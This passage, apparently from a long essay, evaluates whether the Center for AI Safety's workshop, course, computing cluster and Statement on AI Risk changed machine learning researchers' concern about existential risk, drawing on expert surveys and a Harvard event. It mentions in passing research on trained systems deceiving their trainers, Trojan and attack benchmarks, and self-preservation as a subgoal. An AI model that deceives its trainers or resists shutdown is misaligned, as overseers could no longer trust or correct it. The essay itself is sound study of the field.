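Another interpretation that fits the sum is that there is a 20 percent chance that one of the 400 attendees moves to a topic with a relevance of 100, and a 20 percent chance that one moves to a topic with a relevance of 3. This is probably closer to what the modellers intended, since they explained on LessWrong that they had multiplied probabilities by relevance scores. It would be unsurprising if one person in 400 changed direction after a good conversation. But nearly all of the social's estimated benefit would then depend on an unlikely move by one person to the first topic, and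 on the Center's judgement that this topic is 100 times as relevant as robustness.

The modellers gave the LessWrong explanation in reply to a different reader, who had asked how they estimated the number of "conversions" at the social and the workshop. They said they would prefer to survey participants before and after in future, and were open to finding that their numbers were wrong. They also argued that the ranking of the programmes didn't depend much on conversions, because the assumed effects on research topics differed only about twofold between programmes, while the cost per participant differed about twentyfold.

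The reader replied that if workshops converted 100 times as many people as socials, or the reverse, the ranking would surely change. The twofold difference was also a guess, and the reader still had no strong sense of why the practitioners believed their figures. This objection seems right. The modellers' argument may help somebody choose between paying for a social and a workshop, but it assumes that both work.

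### What publication records could show

In its annual reviews for 2023 and 2024, the Center doesn't report the kind of comparison the footnote recommended. To make one, researchers would start with everyone who submitted a paper to the 2022 workshop and find a similar group, perhaps people who submitted to other NeurIPS workshops that year and had published on similar topics. They would then classify both groups' papers from the three years before and the three years after the workshop, and compare how much the share of safety papers changed in each group. The Center could have compared its Scholars with rejected applicants in a similar way.

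The earlier records matter because a researcher who submits to a safety workshop may already be shifting towards safety research. Ideally, all groups would have been increasing their safety work at the same rate before the workshop.

A study like this couldn't easily confirm the Center's assumption, because the assumed effect is so small. In the reader's run of the code, the Trojan challenge had about 210 contenders. A rise from 50 to 51 percent in Trojan research would mean that about two of them changed topic, or fewer if the engineers are excluded. A simple comparison between two groups would need about 39,000 researchers in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference at the usual significance level. Comparing people with their own earlier records would reduce that number, but probably not to a couple of hundred. The study could detect a much larger effect.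 If a tenth of the workshop's authors had moved into safety because of it, publication records might well show this.

Without such a study, one can look at what particular participants did, starting with the four Oxford researchers who won a best-paper award at the workshop. Their winning paper was about preventing side effects, a standard safety problem, and one of them, Joar Skalse, had co-written an influential 2019 paper on how a trained system might come to deceive its trainers. The award may have encouraged them or helped with a job application, but it didn't introduce them to AI safety, so the workshop would deserve little credit for any later work they published on the subject.

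Two of the workshop's three panellists, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, later co-wrote papers that used the Center's computing cluster. Li's was a broad assessment of how trustworthy GPT models are, and Mazeika and Hendrycks were among her co-authors. This doesn't show that the workshop changed what either panellist worked on, because organisers usually invite panellists who already have something to say about the topic, and researchers who know each other may collaborate without a workshop. David Krueger, listed as a host of the 2022 social, also has a paper on the cluster's list, but he had been writing about existential safety since at least 2020.

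### The computing cluster

The cluster has a much longer record than the workshop. It opened in February 2023 and, according to the Center for AI Safety, consists of 256 A100s, processors widely used to train and run large models. Few academics can afford that much computing power. By November 2023 the cluster had supported 63 projects and 32 papers. According to the center, about 350 researchers had used it by the end of 2024, producing 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations.

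The Center also asked users of its computing cluster what they would have done without it, which is a better question than how many papers they had written. In its review of 2023, the Center reported that 70 percent of the labs that responded said their project would not have been possible in its current scope, and the other 30 percent said the cluster had significantly accelerated their progress. The review doesn't give the number of labs that responded, and people who receive free computing have a reason to tell the provider it is valuable.

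Even if every answer was accurate, a project that couldn't have been done "in its current scope" without the cluster might still have been done on a smaller scale. A group that tested an attack on a large language model might otherwise have tested it on a smaller one and written a weaker paper on the same topic. The survey is reasonable evidence that the cluster made safety projects bigger or faster, which is worth paying for, but not that it led people to take up safety who would otherwise have studied something else.

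The rules for using the cluster make that even less likely. The Center designed it for researchers already working on machine learning safety, and pointed applicants to the 2021 agenda and the ML safety course for suitable topics. It later limited new outside applications to researchers who already had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, the funder of SafeBench.

The cluster might have changed what researchers worked on, because the Center said it might consider projects in other areas if applicants justified their impact on ML safety. A professor who needed computing power could have chosen a new project to meet this condition, or kept her old one and written a paragraph justifying it, much as a workshop author could add an appendix to a paper. The list of papers doesn't show which projects were accepted this way.

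The total also includes the Center's own research. The benchmark of ethical behaviour in text games, the work on AI transparency and HarmBench are all on the list, with Hendrycks among their authors. These papers may be valuable, but Hendrycks did not need to be recruited, so his work on them is not evidence that field-building changed what researchers worked on.

Estimating how many of the 109 papers existed because of the cluster would require knowing what similar researchers published after they applied and were narrowly rejected.

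A change of topic would be weak evidence that a researcher's concerns had changed. One of the papers proposes better ways to detect Android malware, and another offers a large collection of vulnerable code for training models to find software flaws. Both fit the agenda's section on cyberdefence, but a computer security group could do the same work with only ordinary security threats in mind. Finding out why the researchers chose these topics would require asking them, preferably before they applied for the computing time and again after they had finished using it.

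## Whether events outside the programme explain the change in concern

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days before the Center's NeurIPS workshop. Even if the Center had surveyed everyone at the workshop beforehand and again six months later, and found that they had become much more worried about catastrophe, it couldn't have shown that its own work was the cause. Researchers may instead have become more worried because the models improved and famous scientists said publicly that they were worried. If so, concern would have risen among people who had never heard of the Center's courses or prizes as well as among those who had.

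### A crowded calendar

| When | What the Center was doing | What else researchers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Teaching ML Safety Scholars | Steady progress, but nothing as prominent as ChatGPT |
| 30 September 2022 | Closing submissions to the workshop | The same |
| 9 December 2022 | Holding the workshop | ChatGPT, then nine days old |
| February to April 2023 | Teaching an online cohort, opening the computing cluster | GPT-4, and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments |
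| June to August 2023 | Teaching a second cohort | The Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May |

Authors submitted their workshop papers two months before ChatGPT came out, and the Scholars answered their exit survey in the summer, so neither group was reacting to it. But anything the Center measured from December 2022 onwards would have mixed the programme's effect with the effect of outside events. That includes the follow-up survey of Scholars that Woodside planned for the spring, and any changes in workshop authors' research topics, since many other researchers also moved into language-model safety in 2023.

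The Statement on AI Risk is hard to count as an outside event because the Center published it. It named the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its review of the year, the Center credited the statement with firmly establishing extinction risk as an acceptable topic of public discussion.

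There is some evidence that events outside the programme explain the change in concern. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), an April article for *New Scientist*, described the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughing at a question about whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. When asked about the statement a few weeks later, she said that to seize AI's opportunities "we must first mitigate its risks". The President of the European Commission quoted the whole statement in her State of the Union address.

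Politicians aren't machine learning researchers, though, and the statement worked differently from the courses and workshops. It named extinction outright and offered no technical problem to work on. If it changed a robustness researcher's mind, the Center deserves some credit, but the change didn't come from its strategy of starting with ordinary problems.

### Alignment as a useful tool

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, gives a fuller version of the rival explanation in the third part of his "Diary of a 'Doomer'", a LessWrong essay that had appeared by late April 2026. One listing names him as a host of the 2022 social.

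In 2020, GPT-3 could do many tasks, but getting it to do them took specialised skill. Methods for making a model do what people want, which alignment researchers had been studying for their own reasons, suddenly had commercial value. Krueger argues that the field took up alignment because it was useful, and that intellectual curiosity and fear of extinction played little part. Within a few years, researchers generally accepted that there was an alignment problem, but their default view was that it wasn't existential.

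This is fairly direct evidence against Hendrycks's hope that work on familiar risks would prepare researchers for stranger ones. Many people took up a safety problem for ordinary reasons, as the 2021 agenda had invited them to, but by Krueger's account most of them didn't seriously engage with existential risk.

He thinks serious worry came from seeing how well the models worked. In 2021, and more so in 2022, professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had began asking him what they should do about the danger. If he is right, the change started before ChatGPT, so the Scholars may have been responding to better models too in the summer of 2022.

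Krueger is a useful witness to what people said at conferences, but a frightened professor was much more likely to seek him out than an indifferent one. He also sounds more confident looking back in the essay than he did at the time. In the essay, he describes existential risk becoming a mainstream worry among researchers in 2022, but in his *New Scientist* article, nearly five months after ChatGPT's release, he asked why so many of them still dismissed it. The two accounts are compatible, since he acknowledges in the essay that not everybody was worried, but the 2023 article is probably the better guide to how much resistance remained.

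Carlini, one of Hendrycks's co-authors on the 2021 agenda, went through a similar change. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, he recalls attending an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2 on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right only because GPT-2 was not capable enough to hurt anyone, and that the people who warned about later systems had the better argument. Carlini was already well known for breaking defences against adversarial examples, but this work evidently hadn't made him receptive to the warning. He is only one person, but his story fits Krueger's account better than Hendrycks's.

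### The case that field-building prepared the way

Better models can worry a researcher without giving her a way to act on that worry. By December 2022 she could take a free course, choose from a list of open problems or read a guide to how her work might reduce existential risk. Two months later she could also apply for free computing. The professors who approached Krueger also found someone who had been thinking about the question for a decade. He says he initiated the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center was by then able to publish.

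Field-building may also have made the subject safer to discuss. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. A NeurIPS workshop that openly discussed existential risk might have weakened that taboo a little.

If this is right, it makes little sense to divide the credit between the programme and the models, because the combination did the work. In symbols,

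concern = starting level + a·M + b·P + c·M·P

where M is 1 for someone who has seen the new models and P is 1 for someone who has taken part in the programme (each is otherwise 0). The programme's defenders can accept that b is small, provided that c is large. In that case, people who took the course before ChatGPT should have become more worried during 2023 than similar people who hadn't taken it. The Center had about a hundred Scholars it could have asked.

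When ChatGPT came out, the Center hadn't yet held its workshop or opened its cluster. Others had started preparing the field much earlier, including Amodei, Olah and their colleagues in 2016. Field-building as a whole may well have helped researchers respond to the new models, but the Center's share of it was probably modest.

### Surveys of the whole field

If ChatGPT and the public warnings made researchers in general more worried, anonymous surveys from before and after these events should show a rise in concern. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues, in June to August 2022 and again in October 2023. They reused most of the questions from a 2016 survey.

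Researchers answering the main question had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
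| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who wanted society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The median didn't move after ChatGPT, and the other two measures of an extremely bad outcome fell. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the ten-point fall from 48 to 38 percent, because the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, with 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. Researchers clearly responded to the new models, since they brought their forecast of human-level machines forward by 13 years, but on average they didn't think disaster any more likely.

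Answers to more direct questions about extinction followed a similar pattern. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5 percent in both years. It was 10 percent in both years when the question specified that humans had failed to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because the second question covers only some of the outcomes covered by the first. But different people answered the two questions, and Grace (2022) suggested that the median fell near the divide between answers of 5 and 10 percent.

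The clearest increases in concern came between 2016 and 2022. Support for prioritising safety research rose by 19 points in those six years and by only 2 in the following year, which is within the margin of error. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, reports in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) that the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 to 9 percent over the same period as the larger increase. ChatGPT and the Center's workshop both came after these increases, so neither can explain them. The agenda had been out for only nine months when the 2022 survey began.

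These comparisons could still miss a change. The surveys didn't follow the same people, so older researchers may have grown more worried while less worried newcomers lowered the average. The 2023 survey also covered six venues instead of two, though researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. And because many people answer with round numbers, the median can stay at 5 percent even when opinions shift.

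The survey's critics object mostly to its wording. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. This sensitivity to wording is a good reason not to take the 5 percent literally, but it matters less for the change between 2022 and 2023, because the wording of the main question stayed the same.

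### Private concern and public silence

Hendrycks and Woodside had no recent survey to rely on when they judged that academics weren't receptive to existential risk. In August 2022 Grace reported that nearly half of the respondents to a survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and only a quarter gave it zero. Krueger could still be right about the taboo, since people may admit in an anonymous survey what they wouldn't tell a colleague. If so, the Statement on AI Risk may have changed what researchers were willing to say more than what they believed, and some of the apparent rise in concern after 2022 would be people admitting to a worry they already had.

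A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent without letting it affect her work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent of respondents thought this was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally didn't think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

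Researchers mention extinction much less often when the survey question is open-ended. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, writing as a member of the team, answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not".

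The two surveys are compatible, because someone can fear extinction but fear misinformation more. In the 2023 survey, 86 percent of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open-ended question is a good measure of what comes to mind first, but it would miss a researcher whose second-greatest worry is extinction.

Both surveys may also have drawn unrepresentative respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025 to defend her surveys, notes that 15 percent of the researchers she contacted in 2023 took part, compared with 4 percent in the London survey. Her invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction, so a high turnout among people already worried about AI can't explain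 that figure.

There are no comparable results from after 2023. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon", and AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put one of the extinction questions to 241 AI models and still used the researchers' 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

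In a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, as much as a single hurricane can cause. The result shows that experts were worried about serious harm from AI, but it can't be compared with the 5 percent for extinction to find a trend.

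Surveys of the whole field can't detect an effect as small as the Center's is likely to have been, because most researchers never encountered its programme. Grace and colleagues found about 21,800 authors for their 2023 survey. Suppose the programme had reached 1,000 of them and raised each one's estimate of disaster by 10 percentage points, a generous assumption on both counts. The average for the whole field would have risen by

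(1,000 / 21,800) × 10 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

This would have been too small to notice beside a five-point fall. The surveys are therefore evidence against the idea that ChatGPT made the whole field more worried about extinction, but they don't show whether the Center persuaded the people it reached.

### Whether hearing the arguments raises concern

Researchers who have thought more about AI's dangers seem to worry more. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9 percent chance of extinction, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

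They also report that 71 percent of those who had thought more about it put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. That conflicts with another of their tables, where the median for people who had thought more is 5 percent, so the extinction figures are safer to use.

Field found a similar pattern among his 111 experts, most of them academics. He asked how well they knew terms from AI safety, such as "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, like self-preservation. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23) or to think that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI (−0.30).

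Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This is plausible, but the correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the corresponding answer. Familiarity had almost no correlation with whether experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the statement closest to the Center's aim. Safety researchers alone could also have produced some of the pattern, because they were both more familiar with the terms and more worried. They made up about 9 percent of the sample, and most came through a safety fellowship.

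Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect. He randomly assigned each expert a short reading and asked for their views before and after it. Three readings warned about dangerous technology: one by Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy and one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious use, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Experts became slightly more concerned, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the readings had similar effects.

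Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per group if the groups were equal. With two groups that size, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in their final answers only if the true difference was about one point on the five-point scale. Asking the same people before and after would make somewhat smaller differences detectable. The study could still have missed a moderate effect, and five minutes of reading is a weak test of what a ten-week course might do.

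The largest shift comes from a book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered the surveys both before and after the event.

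| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move by whole ranges, and it moved from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The mean rose by about 6 points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

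People who knew less about the arguments beforehand raised their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard a little, 60 percent raised their estimates, nobody lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. All these groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the larger rise among people who knew less.

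This is good evidence that an hour of explicit argument can change some answers straight away. But Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and people who had just heard him may have felt pressure to agree, even anonymously. There was no comparison group and no later survey. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. Only eight were faculty members or academic researchers. The survey question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the audience's estimates.

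The pattern among newcomers could be encouraging for the Center, because Field's results suggest that most machine learning researchers are new to these arguments, however well they know the technology. It is less encouraging for ML Safety Scholars, where most graduates had already encountered the ideas. But unlike the Harvard audience, a robustness researcher who attends a workshop for its papers on adversarial examples hasn't chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction. Field's experts are much more like this researcher, and their views hardly changed. Neither study paired the argument with a technical problem, so neither can show whether working on robustness first would make such a researcher more willing to listen.
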